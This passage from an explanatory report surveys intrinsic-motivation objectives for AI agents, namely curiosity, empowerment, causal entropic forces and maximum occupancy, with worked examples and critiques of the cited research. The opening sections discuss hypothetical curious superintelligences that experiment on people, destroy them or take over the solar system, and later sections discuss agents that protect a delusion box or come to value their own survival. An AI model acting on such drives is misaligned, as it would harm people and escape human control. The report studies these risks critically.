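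However, captivity can limit what an agent learns. Someone who studies only caged animals learns little about how they live in the wild, and an agent that wanted to understand a free civilisation would need to observe one. This gives a curious AI a reason to leave some people free for some time, but if it has other questions, it can experiment on the rest.

### When interest ends

Curiosity gives an agent a reason to protect what it studies only until it has learned what it wants to know. Schmidhuber himself says that AIs will stay fascinated with life while they don't fully understand it. Alexander gives the example of scientists who kept colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, learned the answer, and went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

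An AI that found people interesting might still not need them alive for very long. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience and run simulations instead, most of them crude because crude ones take less computing power. It would eventually lose interest in the simulations too and use the Earth's atoms for something like a giant particle accelerator. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that values humanity as part of its history could keep preserved brains or a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged.

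A defender of Musk's argument could reply that a living civilisation produces new patterns for as long as it lasts, because people keep having children and inventing things, whereas a stored record of it would stop changing. An agent that destroyed humanity would lose everything it could have learned from what people did next. If it were unsure how much that would be, it would have a reason to wait, because it could always destroy people later but might never be able to bring them back.

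This is a good reason for a patient agent not to act hastily, but simulated people might also produce new patterns, and faster. The benefit of waiting also has to exceed what the agent could learn by using the same resources for something else.

A curious AI might give up very little by sparing people. Schmidhuber notes in the Scientific American essay that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and he expects most AIs to leave for space, where there are far more resources. If a curious AI learned in proportion to the energy it had, and could capture all the rest of the sun's light, leaving the biosphere its share would reduce the AI's learning by less than one part in a billion. Even a very slight interest in people could then be enough to save them.

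An agent with no interest in people would still take the last billionth, unless collecting it took more effort than it was worth. Schmidhuber also accepts much of the argument that curiosity leads to power. He expects self-replicating robot factories to transform the solar system, then the galaxy and eventually the rest of the reachable universe, and thinks humans will play no significant part in this. People would survive because they were too small to matter and still slightly interesting, and they would control neither condition.

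### Building the right kind of curiosity

Even if some form of curiosity would be good for people, developers would have to train an AI to have that particular form. Alexander imagines developers rewarding an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI goes on to find lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. That goal would explain everything it had done so far, but once it was powerful enough it might destroy the solar system, because it could be completely certain about an empty one. In terms of the four rooms, the developers wanted an agent that would seek out the code room, but this one would turn it into a blank room.

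He also considers an AI that is curious about things that exist but not things that might exist. It could behave well throughout training and later stop people from having children, since it has no interest in the children they might have, and more people would only complicate its work.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2025 incident as evidence that developers lack this kind of control. xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations, and Musk complained that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". The incident shows that xAI could not reliably get the behaviour it wanted from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about curiosity itself, because an instruction about what claims to make is very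 different from a reward for learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan would fail even if xAI had full control. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to discover truths. This objection is weaker against an AI that cares about truth among other things. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for making the AI safe.

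For now, he would rather developers build AIs that follow orders. Musk could order such an AI to be as curious as possible, and if it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI whose sole goal was curiosity would stop only if it expected to learn more by stopping.

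## Empowerment: how much an agent can control its own future

The agent has nothing to learn in the control room, so none of the drives described so far would send it there. But that is the only room where its choices affect what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could affect what happens.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, explain the idea behind empowerment with examples from human behaviour. People accumulate money, try to become leaders and look after their health. These help them survive in different ways, but all give them more control over what happens next. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, had already proposed a similar rule: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." An agent that seeks empowerment considers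 only what it could do from where it is now, so it can still prefer one place to another when it has nothing left to learn.

### The definition

Think of the agent's next n actions as the input to a channel, and of what its sensors show afterwards as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ), taken over all ways of choosing the n actions from situation s

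Here Sₙ is the observation after the last action, and n is called the horizon. In a deterministic world the formula becomes much simpler. The mutual information is H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ), and the second term is zero because the actions fix the outcome. The first term is largest when all the outcomes within reach are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one sequence of actions for each outcome and using these sequences equally often. With N reachable outcomes,

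Eₙ(s) = log₂ N

An agent in the control room can press the buttons in about 16.8 million different ways over 12 steps, but the last press alone decides what the screen shows at the end. There are only four possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whether the horizon is 1 step or 12. For a horizon of 12 steps, the rooms score as follows, in bits:

| Room | Uncertainty about the last screen | Uncertainty left once the presses are known | Empowerment |
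|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code, before learning the cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code, after learning the cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control, using all buttons equally | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that receives its empowerment as a reward at every step will go to the control room and stay there. Unlike information gain, this reward never runs out, because the thousandth step still earns 2 bits. But under this drive the agent has no reason to press one button rather than another, since all four states leave it with the same options. Empowerment also doesn't measure whether any of the outcomes are worth having, unlike POWER, which Turner and colleagues base on an agent's possible goals.

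### Why noise does not pay

Randomness can add outcomes without adding control. Suppose the control room had a fifth button that showed one of four new states, E, F, G or H, at random. The screen could then show eight states, but the agent would have only five options, because it could not choose among the new four. Its empowerment would rise to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, not log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Noise in the existing buttons would reduce the agent's empowerment. If each button worked only 70% of the time and otherwise produced one of the other three states at random, the agent could still reach all four states, but its empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 0.64. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where empowerment is low because an agent can't control where it ends up.

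The television with a remote control, which caused trouble for agents rewarded for prediction error, also has little appeal for an agent rewarded for empowerment. If the remote only switches to a random channel, the agent can choose between leaving the picture alone and changing it to something unpredictable. That choice gives it at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many channels there are.

All this assumes that the agent knows what its actions do. Suppose it entered the control room without knowing which button produced which state, and considered every arrangement equally likely. Its world model would predict the same mixture of outcomes for every button, so the empowerment it calculated for its next press would be 0. An agent that only sought states where its current model predicted the most control would have no reason to try unfamiliar buttons. *From Curiosity to Competence* points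 out that agents built to maximise empowerment often assume a fixed world model, so they overlook how exploring could change it.

### Having options and using them

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the channel's capacity, from effective empowerment, the influence that an agent's actual behaviour has on its future. An agent in the control room that always presses A has 2 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment.

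They illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. The hiker gains effective empowerment by walking down one of those trails when others were available. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one. Driving uses fuel, so an agent rewarded only for potential empowerment would have a reason to fill the tank and then leave the car parked, unless the trip led somewhere with even more options.

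*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes that the 2005 formula describes an agent that chooses all n actions in advance. The formula can therefore badly underestimate the control of an agent that can react to what happens along the way. For example, a lamp's switch might be rewired at random before each use, with a sign briefly showing which position means "on" before the agent sets the switch. An agent that chose a position before seeing the sign would have no influence on whether the lamp ended up on, so its empowerment over the lamp would be 0. An agent that could read the sign first would have 1 bit.

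In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy extended the definition to agents that react. His version adds up, over all the steps, how much the agent's actions so far tell us about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations have already told us:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

This quantity is called directed information. It counts every observation along the way, so 12 steps in the control room give 24 bits instead of 2. The ranking of the four rooms stays the same, but figures from the two definitions can't be compared directly.

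### Horizon and senses

How far ahead the agent looks can change which places it prefers. For example, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid might be able to move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, at each step. In two steps, it can reach 13 squares from the centre but only 6 from a corner, so the centre scores 3.70 bits and the corner 2.58. In eight steps, it can reach all 25 squares from anywhere. Every square then scores 4.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to leave the corner.

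Ji and colleagues computed empowerment on grids with a narrow door between two halves. When the agent looked only a step or two ahead, the highest scores could lie in the middle of each half. When it looked about 20 steps ahead, they were at the door, from which the agent could quickly reach either side. In another grid, a key at the end of a corridor opened closed areas. An agent seeking potential empowerment picked up the key and carried it to the middle of the room, although it received no reward for using keys.

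The result also depends on what the agent senses. If the agent in the four rooms could feel which button it had just pressed, its next observation would include something it completely controlled. All four rooms would then score 2 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the control room. To avoid this, designers have to decide which observations count. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make the choice explicit with a term in the formula that selects the parts of the world an agent seeks to control.

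Empowerment is therefore more vulnerable to Ring and Orseau's delusion box than information gain is. An agent with the box can choose any observation it likes, so its empowerment is as high as its sensors allow, whatever is happening outside. Having access to the box is enough, even if the agent never uses it. Such an agent would want to keep the box working, and would gain from controlling anything else only if that helped protect the box.

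### Preparation for later tasks

Supporters of empowerment have often argued that an agent with many options will be ready for whatever it has to do next. In 2014, Salge and two colleagues called a version of this claim the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. Ji and colleagues proved a limited form of it for a world with a finite number of states, each with an independent random reward, where the agent finds out the rewards before choosing its best skill. In such a world, the agent's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information that its choice of skill carries about its future. More empowerment therefore raises this minimum.

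More empowerment doesn't always bring more reward. Suppose an agent can choose reliably between two prizes in one place. In another place it can choose among three, but it gets its choice only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment in the first place and only 0.66 in the second. But if the prizes' values vary at random around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its expected reward is 0.56 in the first place and 0.59 in the second. It does slightly better where it has less control because it has more prizes to choose from.

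The gap can be much larger when quantities vary continuously. A robot arm that can stop at any of a billion positions within a millimetre has about 30 bits of empowerment over its position, but hardly any task depends on such small differences. Ji and colleagues show that empowerment can grow without limit in such worlds while its benefit for any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero. Empowerment can also be useless when the agent has a lot of control over things that don't affect the reward and none over those that do.

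### How to calculate it

In small worlds, researchers can calculate empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability, then measures the KL divergence between each action's outcome distribution and the average outcome distribution. It multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of that divergence, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats the measurement and update.

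Suppose a lamp has three buttons: one turns it on, one turns it off, and one leaves the result to a coin flip. If all three are used equally, the choice of button carries 0.67 bits of information about the lamp's state. The first two buttons each have a divergence of 1 bit and the third has none, so after one round the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the information rises to 0.8 bits. The next round raises it to 0.89. With further rounds, the probability of the coin-flip button approaches zero and the information approaches 1 bit.

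Checking every action sequence becomes impractical over longer horizons. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with 17 actions, there are about 2 trillion different sequences of 10 actions. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues sampled the sequences instead and applied the method to agents that could rearrange a world made of blocks. Agents with different bodies left recognisably different structures. When the world contained a hazard, the agents first made sure they would survive and then made more of the world accessible to themselves.

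For continuous movement, Shah and colleagues treat the agent's actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise run by itself. They limit the total strength of the pushes and add noise to the sensors, because without noise the agent could send unlimited information through tiny differences. They then calculate the channel capacity by concentrating the pushes where they have the clearest effect. They use this method to study groups of agents that seek their own or one another's empowerment.

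In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende introduced deep learning to the problem. Their method, VIM, trains a neural network to guess from the outcome what the agent did. If Z is what the agent did and S is the outcome, then any guesser q gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(Z; S) ≥ E[ log₂ ( q(z | s) / p(z) ) ]

Suppose the agent has four equally likely plans. If a guesser always gives the right plan a probability of 1/2, the outcome carries at least log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit of information about the plan. A perfect guesser would show 2 bits. A bad guesser underestimates empowerment, so researchers can train the guesser and the agent together to raise the estimate. VIM worked in simple settings, but it required the agent to commit to whole sequences of actions, and its training was often unstable.

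### Skills as a measure of options

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), a method that works in much larger settings. SEE uses two policies. In each episode, the first policy controls the agent for 100 steps. The system then picks a skill at random, and the second policy carries out that skill for the rest of the episode. At the start of training, a skill is a set of numbers with no meaning.

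A classifier estimates from the later states which skill the agent used. The second policy earns more reward when the classifier can identify the skill more easily, so it learns skills that lead to recognisably different places. The average score of eight random skills estimates how much empowerment the agent had when it switched policies. The first policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to bring the agent to places where many different skills work.

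The researchers tested SEE in several simulated environments:

| Environment | What counted towards empowerment | What the first policy did | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a legged robot in an arena with a ball | All 42 measurements of the robot and ball | Went to the middle of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| AntSoccer, in the same arena | The ball's position (2 numbers) | Went to the ball | Kicked it in different directions |
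| BuilderBench, a gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions (9 numbers) | Moved behind the cubes and stayed there | Knocked them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter | The inventory (12 numbers) | Gathered materials and made tools | Built, mined and crafted |

The robot and the arena were the same in the first two tests, so the robot's focus on the ball came from what the researchers chose to count. Over 500 million steps of AntSoccer, the skills moved the ball through 539 of the arena's 576 squares. A version with a more flexible classifier covered only 280. In Ant, that version's estimated empowerment was higher but its behaviour was less useful, because the classifier could recognise skills from slight differences. To discourage this in the robot environments, the researchers added noise to the states given to the classifier. VIM and LatentGCE, another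 earlier method, didn't reliably bring the agent to the centre, the ball or the cubes.

In Craftax-Classic, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, without being rewarded for them. The best result Ji and colleagues found for an earlier intrinsic reward was about 5.5 achievements. The agents collected wood, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, one agent built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables as a defence against enemies. The agents also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, because dying would end their control over the future. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex things. The detailed examples each come from a single training run, though selected scenes from the other runs also show agents altering their surroundings.

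These results don't show that empowerment alone leads to tool use. Ji and colleagues counted only control over the inventory, because an agent that also sought precise control over its health or hunger might learn a skill for losing health. This was sensible, but it also pointed the agent towards gathering and crafting, which account for many of the achievements.

The number of achievements also didn't closely track the accuracy of the empowerment estimate. The skill reward includes a correction that makes the classifier's score a valid lower bound on empowerment, and the researchers phased it in during training. Agents trained without the correction unlocked more than nine achievements, although their scores didn't measure empowerment. Agents trained with the correction from the start unlocked far fewer. Some of the success must therefore come from the exploration that the uncorrected score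 encourages.

### Do people seek empowerment?

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements to make new ones, up to a total of 720. The researchers measured an element's empowerment by counting how many other elements players could make with it. Players can use a human to make 83 elements, such as love and ninja, but can use an alien to make only a UFO. This measure counts options rather than calculating a channel capacity, but it captures the same idea.

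Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had more uses. The regression coefficient was 0.47 for players and 0.04 for simulated random choices. Players were also more likely to continue playing after making elements with many uses (0.41), whereas successful combinations in themselves made them more likely to stop (−0.31). The players couldn't see which combinations would work, so they must have relied on what they knew about the world. The effect of empowerment disappeared in a version of the game without meaningful names for the elements. Players also tended to try elements they had rarely used, so empowerment was only part of what guided them.

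The study doesn't settle whether people value options for their own sake. Someone who only wanted to discover as many elements as possible would also prefer the human to the alien, because the human leads to more discoveries.

Another experiment let people play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a visible score. In the preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported that players who made more progress also scored higher on empowerment and on the variety of states they visited, but not consistently on information gain. In the published version, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) found that all three measures were related to progress in adults. In children aged 8 to 12, information gain was again the exception. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. They suggest that seeking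 variety may be more useful early on, and seeking control later.

The researchers calculated each player's empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, one step at a time, and added it up over all the situations in the game. Situations the player had never explored counted as offering almost no control. A player who gets further meets more situations and can add more to the total, so part of the relationship is built in. AI agents rewarded for a form of information gain scored higher on empowerment than the children did, so a player can evidently end up with a lot of control without seeking it. The comparison included no agents rewarded for empowerment.

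### Plasticity, the reverse of empowerment

An agent's environment also influences the agent. Abel and colleagues call this plasticity, and they measure it by how much information flows from the agent's observations to its later actions. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. They use a generalised form of Capdepuy's directed information, with the agent and its environment swapping roles. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In a two-player poker game, for example, one player's empowerment is the other's plasticity.

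Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't have maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity, which is how much its observations can influence its actions, over the same period. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever works more often in each room to the right, until it controls the light completely in the last one. The mouse can learn the most from the light and respond to it in the leftmost room, whereas in the last room it can learn from the light only what it has just done. An agent could still alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

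This limit applies to an agent's effective empowerment, the influence it actually has. An agent holding a remote control can leave it unused and watch whatever is on, so it can keep its potential empowerment while it learns. Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent only if it has both some empowerment and some plasticity. Judged only by its behaviour in the control room, even an agent that used all four buttons would fail this test, because it would control everything on the screen.

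## Causal entropic forces and the occupation of future paths

Empowerment counts the futures an agent could choose between and leaves out those that depend on chance. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a quantity that includes both. They suggested that a physical system pushed towards states with more varied futures would behave intelligently without any goal. They did not design the quantity as a reward for a learning machine.

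### From entropy to path entropy

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because of entropy. Its long molecules can crumple in far more ways than they can lie straight, so their random motion draws the ends together. Physicists call this an entropic force:

F = T ∇S

T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the system's present state, and ∇S gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

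Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the entropy of the present state with the entropy of the paths that lead away from it. For a system now in state x₀ and a time horizon τ, the causal path entropy is

S_c(x₀, τ) = − k_B Σ P(path | x₀) ln P(path | x₀)

The sum runs over every path of duration τ that starts at x₀, and becomes an integral when the motion is continuous. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, only sets the physical units, so the same quantity can also be expressed in bits. The causal entropic force is then

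F = T_c ∇S_c

No thermometer could measure the "causal path temperature" T_c, which simply sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a walker stands in a corridor of five squares with a drop at each end. At every step, a coin flip sends it one square left or right, and if it falls off, it stays where it lands. Over three steps, the path entropy is 3 bits from the middle square, 2.75 from the squares beside it and 2 from the end squares, because falls cut some paths short. The force pushes the walker towards the middle, and is stronger at the end squares, where moving one square inwards adds 0.75 bits, than at the squares beside the middle, where it adds 0.25.

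The force vanishes in three cases. In an endless corridor, every square has the same possible futures, so no move increases the path entropy. If the horizon shrinks to zero, there are no futures to compare. And if nothing about the system or its surroundings is random, only one path leads from each state, so the path entropy is zero everywhere.

### Four simulations

In the first simulation, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls, so random motion can take the particle along the most varied paths from there.

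In the second, a cart carried a hinged pole that hung downwards. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. When the pole is upright, the cart needs less energy to swing it to any other angle. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through many angles, but always in the same direction, so its movements would be less varied.

The third simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal. One small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lay outside. The large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, which freed the stuck one, and then pushed the freed disc around. Path entropy covers the movements of everything in the system, so freeing an object increases the number of possible paths.

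The fourth represented two animals that had to cooperate. Two discs in separate compartments each had a handle attached to one end of a string. If both discs pulled together, the string would bring a third disc within reach. Each disc followed its own causal entropic force. They lined up, pushed down on both handles at the same time, and then pushed the third disc around.

Wissner-Gross and Freer gave these systems no goal, but they chose much of the setup by hand. They decided which parts of each system the force would act on. In the tool puzzle, they supplied a loose disc that fitted the tube. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose masses and drag forces that made synchronised pulling far more effective than pulling separately, and initial positions that required the discs to coordinate at the start.

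The cart produced interesting behaviour only if the strength of the force exceeded the energy needed to lift the pole and the horizon was longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle. The calculation used the true physics of each system, but Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could learn a model of its world and sample possible futures from it. The puzzles show that path diversity can favour a solution that designers have put within reach. Finding such a solution is much easier than finding a useful tool among hundreds of useless objects.

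### Claims and criticism

In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Wissner-Gross described the idea as a "grand unified theory of intelligence". A video for his company, Entropica, promoted uses ranging from manufacturing to military deployment. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis criticised these ambitions in the New Yorker in 2013, writing that such one-size-fits-all solutions "almost never work", according to a passage reposted on the blog phymath999 (2014). The science writer Philip Ball at first objected to their criticism. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) wrote that after watching the video he thought they had mainly been attacking the claims for Entropica, and that he might have objected too hastily. He still found the paper itself interesting and quite sober.

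In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Enrique Canessa (2013) claims that he had published the main equations about a decade earlier, in a simpler model of particles forming an elastic body.

Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) points out that the simulations give no evidence that such a force exists in nature. That lack of evidence matters for a theory of how intelligence arose, but a designer could program an agent to follow the force even if it doesn't exist in nature. Hilbert Kappen argues that the formula gives a force of zero, which would be a problem for the designer too.

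### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, starts with a system that moves in discrete steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(xₜ) + noise

The function f contains everything predictable about the motion, such as gravity. The noise follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance ν. Since each state depends only on the one before it, the path entropy over T steps splits into a sum:

S(x₀) = s(x₀) + E[s(x₁)] + … + E[s(x_T₋₁)]

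Here s(x) is the uncertainty about the next state when the system is at x. For a Gaussian in one dimension,

s(x) = ½ log₂(2πe ν)

The function f has dropped out, because it moves the centre of the distribution without changing its width. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, every term in the sum is the same, and

S = (T / 2) log₂(2πe ν)

With ν = 1 and 12 steps, this gives a path entropy of 24.6 bits wherever the system starts. The entropy has no gradient, so the force is zero. Kappen says that all of Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples use noise of this kind, so their theory cannot explain the behaviour they reported.

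The same thing happens in the corridor if we replace the drops with walls, where a step into a wall leaves the walker in place. Each coin flip still leads to one of two different squares, so the path entropy over three steps is now 3 bits from every square.

The drops are an example of what Kappen calls absorbing walls. He accepts that such walls would make the path entropy depend on the starting point, although the behaviour would then result entirely from the walls. But he notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe their walls as elastic. In his view, a bounce only replaces a path with its mirror image, which leaves the entropy unchanged.

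The explanation that a particle has more varied futures at the centre of a box is plausible because it holds for final positions. A randomly drifting particle that starts at a wall can end up on only one side of it, so the entropy of its final position is 1 bit lower than for a particle far from any wall. A force based on final positions could therefore push the particle away from the walls, but Wissner-Gross and Freer based theirs on whole paths.

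Kappen considers a way around his result. If some parts of the system are hidden, the visible parts no longer depend only on their own previous state, and the entropy no longer splits into the simple sum. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention this condition, and they write that path diversity covers all of the system's degrees of freedom.

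The other possibility is to treat time as continuous. The path entropy then becomes infinite, so it has to be measured relative to some reference motion. A relative entropy can depend on the starting point and might produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference motion.

They do not seem to have published a reply. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces* lists a small independent reimplementation of the particle in a box that "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably". This is weak evidence, since the new code may contain mistakes. If Kappen is right, the particle's move to the centre must have come from something outside the published definition, perhaps the way the simulation estimated entropy from a sample of paths.

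### Control and chance in the four rooms

Kappen's result requires the randomness to be the same everywhere. In the four rooms of this report it differs from room to room, so path entropy can rank them. Suppose the agent presses buttons at random, and consider all the sequences that the screen could show over 12 steps. The entropy of these sequences has two parts:

H(screens) = I(presses; screens) + H(screens | presses)

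The first part is the variety that comes from the agent's choices, and the second is the variety that remains once somebody knows which buttons it pressed. In bits, the rooms score as follows:

| Room | Due to the presses | Due to other uncertainty | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static, with a coin | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Static, with an eight-sided die | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Code, before learning the cycle | 0 | 3 | 3 |
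| Control | 24 | 0 | 24 |

An agent that maximised path entropy would choose the control room over the original static room. But if the static room's screen showed the roll of an eight-sided die instead of a coin flip, the agent would choose the static room, because each roll adds 3 bits and each button press in the control room adds only 2. Its empowerment in the static room would still be 0, because empowerment includes only the first part of the sum.

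Path entropy also depends on how the agent is expected to behave. If the agent always pressed A in the control room, the screen could follow only one path and the path entropy would be 0, but the agent's potential empowerment would not change.

The two measures give similar results in the simulations because the noise acts on the same parts of the system as the force. Random jolts push the cart along paths that a driver could also choose. Salge and colleagues, who work on empowerment, describe the entropic force as a very similar principle that started from thermodynamics instead of evolution and psychology.

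*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) places empowerment and causal entropic forcing in one family. Its generalised empowerment is the most information that a series of actions can send into a later series of states. Designers can choose how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and which stretch of the future counts. With a single action followed by a whole path, the formula gives a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. This version measures how many distinguishable paths an initial push could cause, so a die roll that the push doesn't affect adds nothing. A controller that used the paper's method to calculate ordinary empowerment also balanced an inverted pendulum without an extrinsic reward. An agent can therefore learn the value of keeping a pole upright without valuing randomness.

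### The maximum occupancy principle

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) used path entropy as a reward for agents that choose their own actions. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to do and experience as many different things as possible over its future, and food and safety matter only because they let it keep doing so.

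They separate the randomness of the agent's behaviour from the randomness of the world. The value of a state s under a policy is

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and H(S′ | s, a) is the uncertainty about the next state after the agent chooses action a. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and γ is the discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only this kind of entropy meets a few natural conditions, including that rarer paths count for more and that the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

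Because the terms add up over time, the highest possible value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = max { α H(A | s) + E[ β H(S′ | s, a) + γ V*(s′) ] }

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action. With entropies in bits, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

2^( [β H(S′ | s, a) + γ E V*(s′)] / α )

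The agent usually takes actions that lead to varied futures, but it always has some chance of taking the others. Under this principle, self-preservation depends heavily on how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose it has four actions at every step, one of which is fatal, and that death leaves it with no further choices. With α = 1, β = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, it chooses the fatal action about once in 59,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, it does so on 9% of steps, because it gives less weight to the choices it would lose.

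### Foraging, noise and repetition

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid world that also had four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. An agent could store up to 100 units of energy, used one at every step and died if it ran out. In the main test, each visit to a food source restored 10 units. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 0, so only the variety of actions counted.

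Over episodes of up to 50,000 steps, the agent built up its energy and explored all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went straight to food with little or no variation. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, even though the researchers made some of its actions random so that it would survive about as long as the first agent. An agent that always moved at random starved before seeing much of the grid.

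In another test, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The agent playing the mouse lured the cat around an obstacle, then ran to the unguarded food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time.

The researchers also created a spatial version of the noisy TV. In one of the four rooms, every action sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. When β was above 0, this randomness counted as a benefit, and a larger β made the room more attractive. More patient agents spent less time there, because they could not move reliably towards food. An agent with a guaranteed energy supply would not have this reason to leave.

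The rooms in this report have no food, so they show what remains without that constraint. With no discounting and α = 1, the scores over 12 steps are:

| Room | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Static, with a coin | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Code, after learning the cycle | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Control | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With β = 0, the agent presses buttons at random and has no preference between rooms. With β = 1, it prefers the static room. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment, because it favours predictable results. A negative β does make the static room unattractive here, but it gives the control room and the blank room the same score, because pressing a dead button at random adds as much to the score as pressing a working one. Adding four more dead buttons to the blank room would raise its score to 36 bits, the highest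 of the four rooms.

When β is positive, the same formula can lead an agent to value another creature's freedom of movement. In one experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the agent was rewarded for the unpredictability of the pet's position, so it would have had the same reason to release the pet into a dangerous place, as long as the pet kept moving.

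The maximum-occupancy paper claims that agents built on empowerment fall into repetitive behaviour. In the four-room grid, an empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. In the cart-pole task, an empowerment agent that looked three steps ahead kept the pole almost upright, while the maximum-occupancy agent swung it from side to side as if dancing.

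This difference follows largely from the objectives. The empowerment agent has no reason to leave a good position, whereas the maximum-occupancy agent is rewarded for varying its behaviour. More varied behaviour therefore shows that the maximum-occupancy objective worked as intended, but not that it is a better goal. Someone who wanted a robot to carry a tray of glasses, for example, would probably prefer the agent that keeps the pole upright.

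Kiefer sets the experimental comparison aside because the experiments mostly used β = 0 and let agents observe their surroundings fully. He also questions whether an urge to survive follows from maximising entropy. The researchers represented death as a state with only one available action, so its entropy is zero. But physical death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its environment, and the matter in the organism's body becomes more disordered. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an agent that maximises entropy, unless the designers have already separated the agent's own actions and states from the rest of the world.

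### Acting on uncertain beliefs

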